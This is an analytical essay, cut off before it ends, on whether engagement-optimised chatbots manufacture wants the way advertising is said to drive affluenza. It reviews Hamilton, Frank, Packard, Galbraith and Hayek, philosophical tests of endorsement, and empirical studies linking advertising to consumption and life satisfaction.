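# Manufactured wants and wellbeing: do AI assistants built for engagement work like the advertising behind affluenza?

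## The affluenza account of consumption and discontent

Affluenza is a name for a condition of rich societies in which people want more than they can afford, borrow and work long hours to get it, and end up no more content than before. Clive Hamilton and Richard Denniss, then both at the Australia Institute, a think tank in Canberra, argued in a 2005 book that Australia had this condition. They blamed much of it on advertising and the media, which in their view keep persuading comfortable people that they lack something.

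A chatbot might do to its users what Hamilton and Denniss say advertising did to consumers. A company that gains when people talk to its software has a reason to make them want to talk to it more, whether or not the talking does them any good. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a general-purpose chatbot that people use mainly for tasks and questions. An AI companion, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot that its maker sells as a friend, partner or character. Makers of both can track engagement, meaning use of the product as measured by messages sent, session length and return visits.

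Whether the likeness holds depends on what the original charge against advertising was, and on how much of it stands up.

### From advertisement to distress

In *Affluenza*, Hamilton and Denniss give the word three dictionary-style definitions: a "bloated, sluggish and unfulfilled feeling" that comes from trying to keep up with the Joneses; an "epidemic of stress, overwork, waste and indebtedness"; and an "unsustainable addiction to economic growth". The word therefore covers a mood, a set of social problems and a national economic policy, and proving one does not prove the others. In *Keeping up with the Joneses*, a review of the book, McLeod traced the word to a 2001 American book by de Graaf, Wann and Naylor, and the complaint to older critics, including Thorstein Veblen, John Kenneth Galbraith and Vance Packard.

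In the public lecture *The Intensification of Consumerism and Reactions Against It*, Hamilton (2006) said that the wider message of advertising is that opulence is normal and within reach. Luxury goods once belonged to about the richest 5 per cent. Then prestige brands brought out cheaper entry-level versions, magazines and television showed everyone how the wealthy live, and people on modest incomes began to compare themselves with the rich.

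Hamilton's favourite example is the barbecue. In the 1980s an Australian typically built one at home from 150 bricks and a hot plate. By 2005 a retailer was selling a six-burner model for $4,990 and a grander one for $6,990. In *Consumption, Debt and the Environment* (2005), a speech in Melbourne, Hamilton conceded that few people buy these models, but he thought their presence in the shop changes what everyone else buys. In his account, a customer who has looked at the $4,990 model is more likely to leave with one at $1,299 than with a standard one at $200 or $300. The anecdote illustrates the mechanism he has in mind but doesn't measure its effect.

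Aspirations that rise this way have no natural stopping point. Hamilton listed plasma televisions, air-conditioning, personal computers, second bathrooms and mobile phones as things that had gone from luxuries to necessities in most Australian homes within ten years. He argued that people who reach the income they were aiming for feel no happier, and then set a higher target instead of questioning the aim. In *Poverty in Australia*, a talk given in Canberra, Hamilton (2005) insisted that the feelings of deprivation are real, because people who see a want as a need feel deprived when it isn't met. He said the advertising industry's purpose is to turn wants into needs.

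People then borrow money and work longer hours to close the gap between their wants and their income. Houses are the main example. The average new Australian house doubled in size between the mid-1950s and 2005, while the average household shrank from 3.3 people in 1970 to 2.6 in 2000. Floor space per person in a new house therefore rose from 40 square metres in 1970 to 85, and owners had to furnish, heat and clean all of it. Household debt climbed steeply, and the average full-time week rose from 38.2 hours in 1982 to 41.9 in 2000, according to figures that Hamilton and Mail (2003) collected in *Downshifting in Australia*. Long hours lead to more spending in turn, because tired people buy things to reward themselves. Hamilton supported this loop with research by economists at the University of Melbourne, who had tested several explanations of long hours against national household data and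 found that high spending, as reflected in household debt, fitted best. The finding does not establish the order of events. People with large mortgages may work long hours because advertising persuaded them to want more, or because houses near their jobs are expensive.

The last step in the account is distress, where the rhetoric goes furthest beyond the evidence. Hamilton and Denniss connect the consumer life with stress, depression and obesity. Speaking in London, Hamilton went further in *The pursuit of wealth and luxury is making us ill*, calling mental illness "a natural response to the hopelessness of modern consumer life". Elsewhere he cites a correlation between materialistic values and low wellbeing, but that would not support so strong a claim.

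### What people say they need

The best-known evidence for the account is one question in a 2002 Newspoll survey for the Australia Institute, which asked Australians whether they agreed that "You cannot afford to buy everything you really need." Sixty-two per cent agreed. Among the richest fifth of households, the figure was 48 per cent according to the institute's *Why Australians Will Never Be Prosperous* (2005), though Hamilton gave it as 46 per cent in talks that year. Australians' real incomes at the time of the survey were about three times those of 1950.

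Hamilton repeated the survey in Britain with the British Market Research Bureau and got nearly the same result. The University of Cambridge reported that 60 per cent of Britons said they could not afford everything they really needed, as did 46 per cent of those in households with more than £35,000 a year and 40 per cent of those above £50,000. Yet 83 per cent of Australians and 87 per cent of Britons also said their society was too materialistic.

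These numbers do show that a sense of not having enough reached far up the income scale in two of the world's richest countries, where it cannot have reflected hunger or cold. Hamilton made the same point by comparing the 62 per cent with answers to more concrete questions. When researchers asked Australians whether they could afford things such as a week's holiday away, a night out once a fortnight or having friends over for a meal, only 5 to 27 per cent said they could not. Perhaps 3 or 4 per cent of households had pawned something, gone without meals or heating, or turned to a welfare organisation for help, so most people who felt short of what they needed were not lacking these basics.

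Newspoll let respondents decide what they "really need", so one person may have had dental work in mind and another an outdoor kitchen. Nobody asked how much advertising the respondents saw, so the answers can't show whether it influenced them. A single survey also can't show a trend. Hamilton claims that wants have grown faster than incomes, and testing that requires an earlier survey with the same wording. If 62 per cent of Australians would have agreed in 1950 too, then wants have only kept pace with incomes, and the epidemic that Hamilton and Denniss date from the early 1990s began long before.

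Income also matters more than Hamilton suggests, and money evidently relieves some of the feeling. Agreement falls from 62 per cent overall to under half in the top fifth, and in Britain it keeps falling within the top group.

There is also an objection in principle. McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, recall Joseph Schumpeter's view that capitalism habitually turns luxuries into necessities, and that critics who ignore this misread its results. A need can be real even if it is new. Hamilton's own 2005 list of inflated needs includes the personal computer and the mobile phone, and a household without either would now struggle to deal with its bank.

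A larger survey gives the account some further support. The Australia Institute's *Australians Will Never Feel Prosperous* (2005) used answers from more than 12,000 people in a national household study. Only 5 per cent of millionaires called themselves prosperous. Nine per cent of people with household incomes under $25,000 were totally satisfied with their finances, the same share as among those above $100,000. When asked about life as a whole, 21 per cent of the poorest group were totally satisfied, compared with 13 per cent of the richest. But "totally satisfied" is the top answer on a scale, so a group could have fewer people choosing it and still be more satisfied on average. The lowest income band also includes many retired people, who may have other reasons to be content.

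### The remedy

Hamilton and Denniss's cure for affluenza is to ignore advertisers, spend less and take back the time. They call people who do this downshifters, and had evidence that there were many. Hamilton and Mail define a downshifter as someone who makes a voluntary, long-term life change that involves earning significantly less and consuming less. Pollsters asked people aged 30 to 59 whether they had made such a change in the past ten years, other than by planned retirement. *Downshifting in Britain* (Hamilton, 2003) reported a parallel survey with a slightly looser filter.

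| | Australia, 2002 | Britain, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 981 | 1,136 |
| Downshifted, narrow definition | 23% | 25% |
| Downshifted, broad definition | 39% | 30% |
| Main reason: more time with family | 35% | about a third |
| Happy with the change | nearly 90% | over 90% |
| Unhappy with the change | 9% | 6% |

The narrow definition leaves out, among others, people who had started a business or stopped work to look after a baby. British downshifters had given up 40 per cent of their income on average.

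Hamilton thought the results revealed a large class of citizens who "consciously reject consumerism", but the downshifters' stated motives hardly support that. In Australia, only 5 per cent gave a less materialistic life as their main reason, and 7 per cent a more environmentally friendly one. They mostly wanted to see their families or be healthier. Although happy, 38 per cent missed the money, and another 17 per cent had found losing it very hard.

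People are also likely to say they are glad of a big decision they made themselves, so a fairer test compares them with people who made no such change. Chhetri, Stimson and Western (2009), in *Understanding the downshifting phenomenon*, surveyed households in south-east Queensland and classed about 28 per cent as downshifters. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Chhetri et al. (2009)* records their average satisfaction as 4.18 on a five-point scale, almost the same as the 4.19 for everyone else, after adjustment for sex, education and other differences. Downshifting may still have helped if downshifters had been less happy to begin with, but none of these surveys measured their satisfaction beforehand.

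### Luxury fever and positional goods

Hamilton took the comparison with the rich largely from Robert Frank, a Cornell economist. In a 1999 book, Frank used the term "luxury fever" to describe how spending by the rich resets what counts as normal and pushes up everyone's spending. Frank's version is more exact than Hamilton's and conflicts with it in one respect.

The affluenza account rests on the idea of a positional good, a good whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in 1976. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, illustrates it with two imaginary choices. He says most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000. But most would also choose four weeks' holiday where others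 get six over two weeks where others get one. Housing is therefore strongly positional and leisure much less so, and this difference causes the harm. Because people compare houses more than leisure, they give up free time to pay for larger houses. If they compared both equally, they would have no reason to make that trade.

In *Supplementing Per-Capita GDP as Measure of Well-Being*, Frank (2011) recalled living in rural Nepal as a Peace Corps volunteer. His two-room house had no running water or electric light, and its grass roof leaked in the heaviest monsoon rain. The house was better than most in the village and he never felt it was inadequate, but in Ithaca, New York, it would have embarrassed his children.

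One household's purchase can become another's need. Suppose a street has five houses of 2,000 square feet, and each family is content if its house is at least as big as the street's average. One family then rebuilds at 3,000 square feet. The average rises to 2,200, and the other four families, who have lost nothing, now feel 200 square feet short. They borrow and extend to 2,200, but this raises the average to 2,360, so they are still 160 short. Another round of building leaves them 128 short. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and the building stops only when all five houses are close to 3,000 square feet. The families are then back where they started relative to their neighbours, except that four of them have a loan they did not want before.

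Frank calls the real-world version an expenditure cascade. When the very rich build bigger mansions, they shift the frame of reference for the nearly rich who mix with them. The nearly rich then build bigger too, and so on down the income ladder. Frank thinks this is the simplest explanation for why the median new house in the United States grew from 1,570 square feet in 1970 to more than 2,300 in 2007, while median incomes rose much less. He estimates that the median earner had to work 41.5 hours a month to pay for a median-priced house in 1970 and 67.4 hours in 2000. Easier credit might also explain part of this.

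*The McMansion Effect* (Bellet, 2019) provides more direct evidence by matching three decades of survey answers with the locations of three million American suburban houses. When very large houses went up nearby, owners became less satisfied with their own homes and more likely to extend them and take on debt, but their opinion of the neighbourhood stayed the same. The effect depended on whether the big houses stood close enough to a road for people to see them. It is modest, however. When the large houses nearby were 10 per cent larger, owners extended their homes by 1.2 per cent on average, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Bigger isn't always better*. At that rate, a house rebuilt 50 per cent larger would lead its neighbours to extend theirs by about 6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent on the imaginary street.

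Frank disagrees with Hamilton about whether people who overconsume are making a mistake. Hamilton and Denniss treat overconsumption as a confusion between wants and needs, which people can learn to recognise. Frank denies that envy or foolishness has much to do with it. In America the better schools tend to be in more expensive neighbourhoods, so a family that doesn't keep up with local house prices sends its children to a worse school. Spending more is sensible for each family but wasteful for all of them together, like an arms race. If that is right, downshifting puts a family at a disadvantage without changing the pressure on everyone else, and the remedy has to be collective. Frank proposes a steeply progressive tax on consumption. His cascade also doesn't depend on advertising, since it needs only rich people with money to spend and houses that others can see.

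### Five links

Put together, the affluenza account is a chain of five claims:

1. A seller earns more when people consume more.
2. The seller supplies a stimulus that makes people want more.
3. Comparison with others keeps those wants ahead of income.
4. People buy and borrow more than they otherwise would.
5. They are no better off for it in wellbeing.

Any of these can be true without the others. On Frank's street, people compare themselves with their neighbours and borrow, but no seller is shaping what they want. A slot machine's owner profits from every extra play, and its design encourages the player to continue, but no comparison with neighbours is needed. The Australian and British surveys provide evidence mostly about comparison and wellbeing, and none about whether advertisements created the wants people reported. That missing evidence matters most for chatbots, because the charge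 against an AI company would be that it created the want.

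## When a want counts as manufactured

Almost every want has causes outside the person who has it. People drink coffee because their parents did and want umbrellas because it rains, and nobody objects to those wants on that account. Calling a want manufactured is a more specific criticism, and most of its terms come from two American books of the late 1950s. Vance Packard, a magazine journalist, described how advertisers tried to create wants, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith asked what would follow if they succeeded.

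### Motivational research

In the 1950s, American advertising agencies hired psychologists to find out why people buy things, and called the work motivational research. Packard (1957), in *The Hidden Persuaders*, traced it partly to ordinary surveys being a poor guide to what people bought. When a brewery asked its customers whether they drank its light or regular beer, more than three times as many said light as regular, even though the brewery had for years been making nine times as much regular as light.

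Products were also growing more alike. Researchers gave 300 smokers cigarettes from three major brands with the labels taped over. Each smoker was loyal to one of the three, but 35 per cent identified their own brand, close to the third expected from guessing. If smokers couldn't taste a difference between brands, advertisers had to give them another reason to prefer one.

The main tool was the depth interview, which market researchers borrowed from psychiatry. The interviewer got a consumer talking freely, sometimes for hours, about the memories, pleasures and worries a product brought to mind. Researchers added tests that got people to reveal themselves indirectly. In one, a cartoon showed a couple beside their parked car. The husband was hunting for his keys, the wife was complaining that this was a fine time to have lost them, and the person taking the test wrote the husband's reply.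 An analyst then looked for a recurring feeling, and the agency built a campaign on it.

Packard's best-known case is a study for Chrysler by Ernest Dichter, a psychologist who had emigrated from Vienna. The historian Daniel Horowitz, who dates the study to 1939, writes in *The Birth of a Salesman* that Chrysler's Plymouth cars were struggling against buyers' loyalty to older brands, and Dichter interviewed 100 consumers to find out why. Convertibles made up only 2 per cent of sales, but they drew people into the showroom, and customers often leaned against one while they discussed buying something more sedate. In the interviews, middle-aged men connected convertibles with youth and freedom. Dichter concluded that the convertible, which men dreamed of, stood for a mistress, and the sedan, which they bought, stood for a wife.

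Dichter therefore advised Chrysler to display convertibles most prominently, even though few people would buy them. His organisation later took full credit for inspiring the hardtop, a car with a fixed roof and the lines of a convertible, which it described as a union of wife and mistress. But General Motors brought the hardtop to the mass market, about ten years after the interviews. Packard doesn't compare dealers who followed Dichter's advice with dealers who didn't, so the study shows how interviews became a sales plan but not whether the plan sold cars.

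Packard listed eight hidden needs that sellers were trying to exploit:

| Hidden need | An example from Packard |
|---|---|
| Emotional security | Home freezers holding more food than the family could eat |
| Reassurance of worth | Soap advertising that would make housework seem important |
| Ego-gratification | Steam-shovel advertisements photographed from over the operator's shoulder |
| Creative outlets | Cake mixes that left the cook to add fresh eggs |
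| Love objects | The pianist Liberace, promoted to older women |
| Sense of power | Motorboats with ever larger engines |
| Sense of roots | Wine like "grandma used to make" |
| Immortality | Life insurance that let a man go on providing for and directing his family |

Freezers are an example of what sellers added. A Chicago agency, Weiss and Geller, noticed that many freezers made no economic sense given the purchase price, the electricity and the leftovers thrown away. Its researchers pointed out that freezers had become popular after the Second World War, when many families were anxious, and argued that a full freezer represented the safety of a childhood home. The agency decided that freezer advertising should take this into account.

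Weiss and Geller appealed to a need for security, and Dichter to middle-aged men's longing for youth, both of which already existed. If the campaigns worked, they linked these old needs to new products that might do little to meet them.

### How far to believe Packard

Much of Packard's evidence came from people who sold motivational research for a living. Dichter charged $500 a day and, in Horowitz's account, promoted himself tirelessly. He claimed that the Plymouth study led Chrysler to place the first car advertisements in women's magazines, but Horowitz found car advertisements in the *Ladies' Home Journal* from early 1938. Clients paid for elaborate studies but often just wanted an hour of Dichter's ideas.

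Packard devoted a chapter to the doubts. A rival researcher, Alfred Politz, complained that gullible marketers were accepting "pure unadulterated balderdash" as science. One soap maker asked two leading firms whether to advertise its soap as a deodorant. One firm reported that people want to lose their body odour and the other that the idea makes them uneasy, so the company advertised a nice clean smell instead. The research director of an agency that had done nearly a hundred such studies admitted that 20 to 30 per cent of its investigations found nothing useful.

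Packard's "most compelling evidence" against all this was that hard-headed companies kept paying for the research. But in the same passage he mentions a survey that found marketing executives had been right, or substantially right, only 58 per cent of the time, so the spending shows only that companies believed in the research.

Salon's *Media Circus*, written just after Packard's death in 1996, faulted him for assuming that persuaders are supremely good at their work. In *Marketing psychology and the hidden persuaders*, Hackley (2007), a professor of marketing, found it implausible that advertising manipulates individuals on the scale Packard described, since researchers still disagree about how advertising works, or whether it does. Hackley thinks advertising's larger influence is social, because it makes expressing oneself through purchases seem normal. That influence would be harder to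 see in any single sale. Packard had little of the sales data or experimental evidence needed to measure how much advertising changes spending.

Many people also remember the book for its treatment of subliminal advertising, which it hardly discusses. Subliminal advertising means flashing a message too briefly for viewers to notice, in the hope that they will act on it. Packard gave this about a page. He repeated a London newspaper's report that a New Jersey cinema had sold more ice cream by this method, then quoted a psychologist who doubted it, and added that the newspaper's sources would not come forward. Even so, *The New York Times* and the Associated Press described the book in their obituaries of Packard as an analysis of subliminal advertising. In the encyclopedia entry *Hidden Persuaders*, Schwarzkopf says Packard discussed a famous test in which the market researcher James Vicary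 flashed messages for cola and popcorn. But Vicary announced that test some months after the book came out, and later admitted that he had too little data to support it. He appears in the book as an expert on the meanings of words and the symbolism of cake. The failure of subliminal advertising therefore doesn't count against Packard, who was writing about advertisements that people could see.

### The dependence effect

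Galbraith's argument needs no theory of the unconscious. His target was the belief that a rich country should always try to produce more, because people's wants are never satisfied. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The case for producing more goods rests on the urgency of the wants they satisfy.
2. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it, and above all the production that satisfies it must not have created it.
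3. As a society grows richer, production creates more and more of its wants.
4. So in a rich society, the urgency of wants no longer justifies producing more, and people may be no better off at a higher level of output.

Galbraith argues that production creates wants passively, when people see what others have and want it too, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship. The families on Frank's imaginary street came to feel short of space in the passive way.

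Galbraith's argument depends on where a want comes from, not on whether it is silly. He imagines a man visited every morning by demons that give him a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. If the demons simply arrive, it makes sense to find the goods that quiet them. But if the man breeds the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them stir them up further, he might ask whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons".

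Galbraith's evidence that production creates wants is mainly the size of advertising budgets, which a later edition puts at about $110 billion in the United States in 1987. This is weak evidence for the same reason that Packard's appeal to paying clients is. Galbraith also argues that a hungry man doesn't need to be told to eat, so a want that advertising can create can't be very urgent. Smoke alarms are a counterexample, because people may need a lot of persuading to buy one even though it may save their lives.

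Even if premise 3 is true, the conclusion depends on what makes people content. Suppose a household owns eight of the ten things it wants. Factories produce the other two and the household buys them, but advertising meanwhile adds two new wants. The household now owns ten things and wants twelve, so it still lacks two. If contentment depends on how many wants remain unmet, the extra production has not made the household more content. If it depends on how much people enjoy what they have, the household may be more content, because it has two more things to enjoy.

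### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He accepted that production creates most wants but denied that this makes them unimportant. He argued that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn all the others from the society around them. Dismissing a want because it isn't innate would therefore mean dismissing the whole of civilisation as unimportant.

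Hayek's main example is literature. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools try to give children a taste for books, and even employ writers to help. By Galbraith's reasoning, pupils' love of poetry would have no value because their teachers had created it.

Hayek also distinguishes influencing a want from determining it. Every producer tries to shape what people want, but producers compete with each other, and the consumer still chooses among their offers. Hayek thinks that even a consumer under pressure from only one producer would learn more from the example of other people. He concedes that if producers could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

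The literature example shows that premise 2 is false. Novels create the want they satisfy, yet that want can still matter a great deal. An objection to a manufactured want therefore has to rest on something other than the want's origin.

A weaker version of Galbraith's conclusion still holds. Economists usually treat a purchase as evidence that the buyer is better off. But when the seller also created the want, the purchase may show only that the selling worked, so we need evidence of benefit other than sales. Such evidence exists for literature, because many people who learned to read novels at school still enjoy them decades later.

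Hayek was confident that no seller determines what a person wants, because rival sellers and the example of other people also shape it. Both influences weaken when someone spends hours alone with a single product.

### Endorsing a desire

Philosophers writing about autonomy have tried to say what makes a desire a person's own, if not its origin. Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Advertising* defines autonomy as the ability to make choices based on one's own beliefs and desires.

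In 1971, Harry Frankfurt proposed an influential test for whether a desire is fully a person's own. It is if the person endorses it, meaning they want it to be the desire that moves them to act. The test relies on the fact that people have desires about their own desires as well as about things. A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish not to want it. Similarly, an unwilling addict craves a drug and wishes the craving had no power over him, while a willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it.

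Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and behavior control*, took up this idea in defence of advertisers. He examined four ways in which advertising might violate autonomy: by producing desires that aren't the consumer's own, by producing irrational desires, by taking away free choice, or by controlling behaviour. He concluded that advertising does none of these intrinsically or frequently. On the first charge, he argued that people accept most of the desires advertising gives them, as they show by repeatedly buying the same product without regret. On the last, he argued that a controller must intend the action, bring it about, and also intend to ensure that every condition needed for it is in place. Advertisers usually rely on desires people already have. Arrington describes advertisements as linking products that people may hardly want with the fulfilment of "other, often subterranean interests",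 as the freezer campaign also tried to do.

Repeat purchases are weaker evidence than Arrington thought, since an unwilling addict makes them too. In his 1987 reply, *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, Crisp raised a different objection, that a buyer may accept a desire only because he doesn't know where it came from. Crisp holds that most people strongly wish not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. A man might disown his desire for a car if he learned that he had it because an advertising agency had linked the car to his daydreams of a mistress.

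Crisp goes further and claims that persuasive advertising removes the possibility of decision. Dichter's study is evidence against this, because the men who daydreamed about convertibles mostly bought sedans. The claim about what people would disown is more promising, but it is a prediction that won't hold for everyone. Packard knew people who understood the persuaders' methods thoroughly and still bought long, colourful cars they admitted they didn't need. He thought irrational acts become "a sort of delicious luxury" when people commit them knowingly, but he objected to people being steered into them unawares.

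It is therefore useful to ask whether a person would still endorse a particular want after learning how it arose. The answer can mislead, because persuasion may shape what people endorse as well as what they want. Someone who has watched luxury advertising since childhood may approve of wanting luxury. In *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy*, Villarán (2015) finds the argument from autonomy weak and turns instead to Kant's principle that people must not treat others merely as means. That principle may be a better reason for calling a campaign wrong, but it concerns the advertiser's conduct and does little to show whether the resulting want serves the person who has it.

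### Wanting without liking

Another test is what happens when people get what they want. Usually people want things they like, and lose interest when the pleasure fades. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, showed that the drive to seek something and the pleasure it gives depend on partly separate brain systems. He calls the drive "wanting" and the pleasure "liking".

Berridge measured liking in rats by watching their faces. A rat licks its lips at a sweet taste and gapes at a bitter one, much as a human baby does. He and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of the rats' brains. The rats stopped feeding themselves and would have starved beside their food. But they licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths, so they still liked sugar but no longer wanted it. Wanting can also increase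 while liking stays the same. Mice with a genetic change that leaves extra dopamine in the brain ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward, but their faces showed no more pleasure when they tasted it.

Robinson and Berridge used the distinction between wanting and liking to explain addiction. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so reminders of the drug set off stronger cravings even as the drug gives less pleasure. Wanting that persists or grows while liking falls is therefore a sign that something has gone wrong, whatever the person thinks about the desire.

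Experiments on rats can't show that a particular shopper is in this state, but researchers can repeatedly ask people how much they want something and how much they enjoyed it last time, as some have done with chatbot users. The answers need careful interpretation, because satisfying a craving nearly always brings relief. A smoker enjoys the first cigarette of the morning partly because it ends a discomfort that earlier cigarettes caused. If that relief counted as a benefit, every addictive product would count as beneficial, and so would the demons in Galbraith's example, because the man they torment enjoys quieting them.

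People can also keep wanting something that disappoints them without being addicted to it. Packard reports that perfume makers in the early 1950s promised women romance but had trouble selling anyone a second bottle. Dichter's institute found women's dressers cluttered with stale jars, unopened bottles and half-used boxes of cosmetics, which it called "dead enthusiasm." When a perfume failed to deliver what its advertising promised, women put their hopes in the next one. The industry had to keep raising those hopes with new products, and more than 250 new trademarks for toilet preparations appeared in 1955.

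### Three questions

These arguments suggest three questions to ask about a want:

1. Did a seller produce it? This means asking whether the person would have the want if the seller had not worked to create it. A yes means only that the want needs a closer look, since Hayek's novels get a yes as well.
2. Would the person endorse it on learning how the seller produced it? The person needs a fair description of the methods, and time to think.
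3. Does satisfying it bring the pleasure the person expected? Relief from a craving that the product itself caused doesn't count.

A want is manufactured if the answer to the first question is yes and at least one of the other two answers is no. The case is strongest when both are no. A want that no seller produced may still be foolish or harmful, but sellers are not to blame for its existence.

A woman might love opera because an opera company ran a scheme at her school. The company sells tickets and hoped to create future customers, so a seller did produce the want. But her want is not manufactured, because she would probably be grateful to learn this and her pleasure has grown as she has come to know the music. A man might instead subscribe because the company's advertising made opera look like a mark of success. If he is bored by the second act every time, his want fails the third question.

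A branded trainer is harder to classify. People would want shoes without any advertising, but the seller used sponsored athletes and limited releases to make them want the logo enough to pay extra for it. Many buyers know this and enjoy the shoes anyway. Others buy to stand out, and find that the feeling fades once their classmates have the same pair or the company brings out a new one. For them the trainer is largely a positional good. The same campaign can therefore produce a manufactured want in buyers who want to stand out and an ordinary taste in the rest.

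The want to examine in a slot machine player is the wish for another spin. People gambled long before there were machines, but designers work hard to strengthen that wish. On many machines, a player can bet on 20 lines at a cent each, win 5 cents back, and hear winning sounds although he has just lost 15 cents. A tourist who spends $20 on an evening's play might find this trick funny and go home having had the fun she came for. But the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed heavy gamblers in Las Vegas who no longer played to win. They played to stay in what they called the machine zone, where they lost awareness of everything else, and some kept going until their money ran out, though they wished they could stop. Their want for another spin fails the second question, and if they carry on after they stop enjoying it, it fails the third as well.

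## Evidence that advertising raises consumption and lowers wellbeing

Hamilton and Denniss made a claim about whole societies, so the example of gamblers who crave another spin they don't enjoy is not enough to support it, because most people never have that craving. For the claim to hold, advertising must increase total consumption and leave people no better off. Economists and psychologists have since tested parts of this claim using supermarket sales, opinion surveys and the addresses of lottery winners.

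### What a television commercial sells

Companies advertise most where and when people already want to buy. A sun cream maker runs its commercials in summer, when it would sell plenty anyway, so simply comparing advertising with sales makes the commercials look more effective than they are.

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, got round this by using the way American television stations sell airtime. Advertisers buy up to 80 per cent of it well in advance, often in bulk, and the leftover slots may be cheap in one city and expensive in another. The week in which a city sees more commercials for a brand is therefore partly accidental. The researchers compared each shop's sales of 288 large packaged-goods brands with its sales of them at other times, allowing for season, month and prices.

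The researchers measured the effect as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales, immediately and over the following year, when advertising rises by 1 per cent. The median was 0.014, so a typical brand that doubled its television advertising would sell about 1 per cent more. For two thirds of the brands, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers did not adjust for place and season, the median was 0.030, so more than half of the apparent effect came from companies advertising where and when sales were already high. They also compared neighbouring counties in different television markets and got almost the same median.

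Older published studies had put the average above 0.15. Experiments in the 1980s that sent different commercials to different households by cable found an average of 0.05 for established products. The newer estimates imply that more than 80 per cent of brands lose money on an additional week of advertising. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may not know this, or may fear for their jobs if it became known. Either way, the finding supports the doubts about Packard's and Galbraith's appeal to advertising budgets.

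These are familiar brands that most shoppers have already tried, and advertising might have a larger effect for a new product or a luxury car. Comparing cities also can't detect an influence that reaches all of them at once. If decades of commercials have made shopping seem the normal way to express oneself, as Hackley believes, they have done so in every city.

### Redirected and added demand

An advertising campaign can raise a product's sales without raising total consumption. Suppose a town buys 1,000 boxes of cereal a week, 500 from each of two makers, and one maker's campaign raises its sales to 520. If the other maker's sales fall to 480, the town buys as much cereal as before. If they stay at 500, the town buys 20 more boxes, but the families who bought them may have spent that much less on bread, leaving their total spending unchanged. The affluenza account depends on people spending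 more in total, which they can do only by saving less, borrowing or earning more.

Shapiro and colleagues measured the sales of each advertised brand, so their figures combine redirected and added demand. The two cereal makers could each find that their own campaign works and still be no better off than if neither had advertised, like the families on Frank's street. The figures may also miss some added demand, because a commercial for one beer can remind a viewer to buy another.

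Evidence that advertising raises total consumer spending is thin. In 1980 the economists Richard Ashley, Clive Granger and Richard Schmalensee tested whether changes in American advertising helped to forecast later consumer spending. They could not show that they did, though they found some signs that spending helped to forecast advertising, as one would expect if companies base their advertising budgets on their sales. National totals are crude and could miss a slow effect, but Hamilton's account still lacks the evidence it needs that advertising raises total spending.

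### Advertising and life satisfaction in Europe

Advertising could still make people discontented without changing how much they buy. *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues, 2019) looked for this effect in roughly 900,000 interviews from 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011. The interviews came from the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, which asks people whether they are very, fairly, not very or not at all satisfied with their lives. The researchers scored the answers from 4 down to 1 and matched them with each country's advertising spending in earlier years.

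Denmark and Portugal differ in far more than their advertising, so the researchers compared each country with itself over time. In simplified form, their regression is:

satisfaction = β × log(past advertising) + personal circumstances + state of the economy + country + year

The country term controls for permanent differences between countries, and the year term controls for changes that affected all of Europe in the same year. Personal circumstances include age, sex, marriage, education, household size and unemployment. The state of the economy means the national unemployment rate and GDP per head. The number of interest is β, and a negative value means that people tend to be less satisfied after their country's advertising has grown unusually fast compared with the country's own average and the European trend.

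For advertising over the previous three years, β was −0.097, with a standard error of 0.036, so chance alone would rarely produce an estimate this far from zero. Michel and colleagues translate this into a fall in life satisfaction of 3 per cent, or 0.09 points on the four-point scale, when advertising doubles. They compare this with half the effect of being married or a quarter of the effect of being unemployed. Their figure is somewhat too high, because they multiply the effect of a 1 per cent change by 100. When advertising doubles, its natural logarithm rises by 0.69, which gives a fall of about 0.07 points. The average would fall by the same amount if one person in fourteen dropped one step, such as from "very satisfied" to "fairly satisfied".

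Several checks supported the result. It held when the researchers controlled for the previous two years' GDP, which makes it less likely that economic booms and slumps explain it. The estimate was also more negative at longer delays, going from −0.051 for advertising in the same year to −0.094 for advertising three years earlier. A country's past satisfaction did not predict its advertising, so companies were apparently not advertising more because people were unhappy.

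Other details fit the theory less well. The negative link came from newspapers and magazines. For television the estimate was positive, though not clearly different from zero, which is odd if glamorous images of wealth lower wellbeing. The researchers also split the period in half and left out Turkey and the former communist countries. All twelve resulting estimates were negative, but none was clearly different from zero. Smaller samples give less precise estimates, but the firm result evidently depends partly on countries whose economies and media were changing in many ways at once.

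The advertising figures have problems too. They average 2.09 per cent of GDP in Croatia and 0.006 per cent in neighbouring Slovenia, a 350-fold gap that probably reflects differences in record-keeping more than in advertising. Comparing each country with itself over time removes such errors only if they stay constant.

Above all, the link between advertising and lower satisfaction is a correlation, as Michel and colleagues acknowledge. Easier credit or growing inequality could cause both more advertising and less satisfaction, and the regression controls for neither. The study also didn't measure how many advertisements each person saw or what they wanted, so it can't show whether any effect comes from advertising making people want more or from it being a nuisance.

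### Materialism and wellbeing

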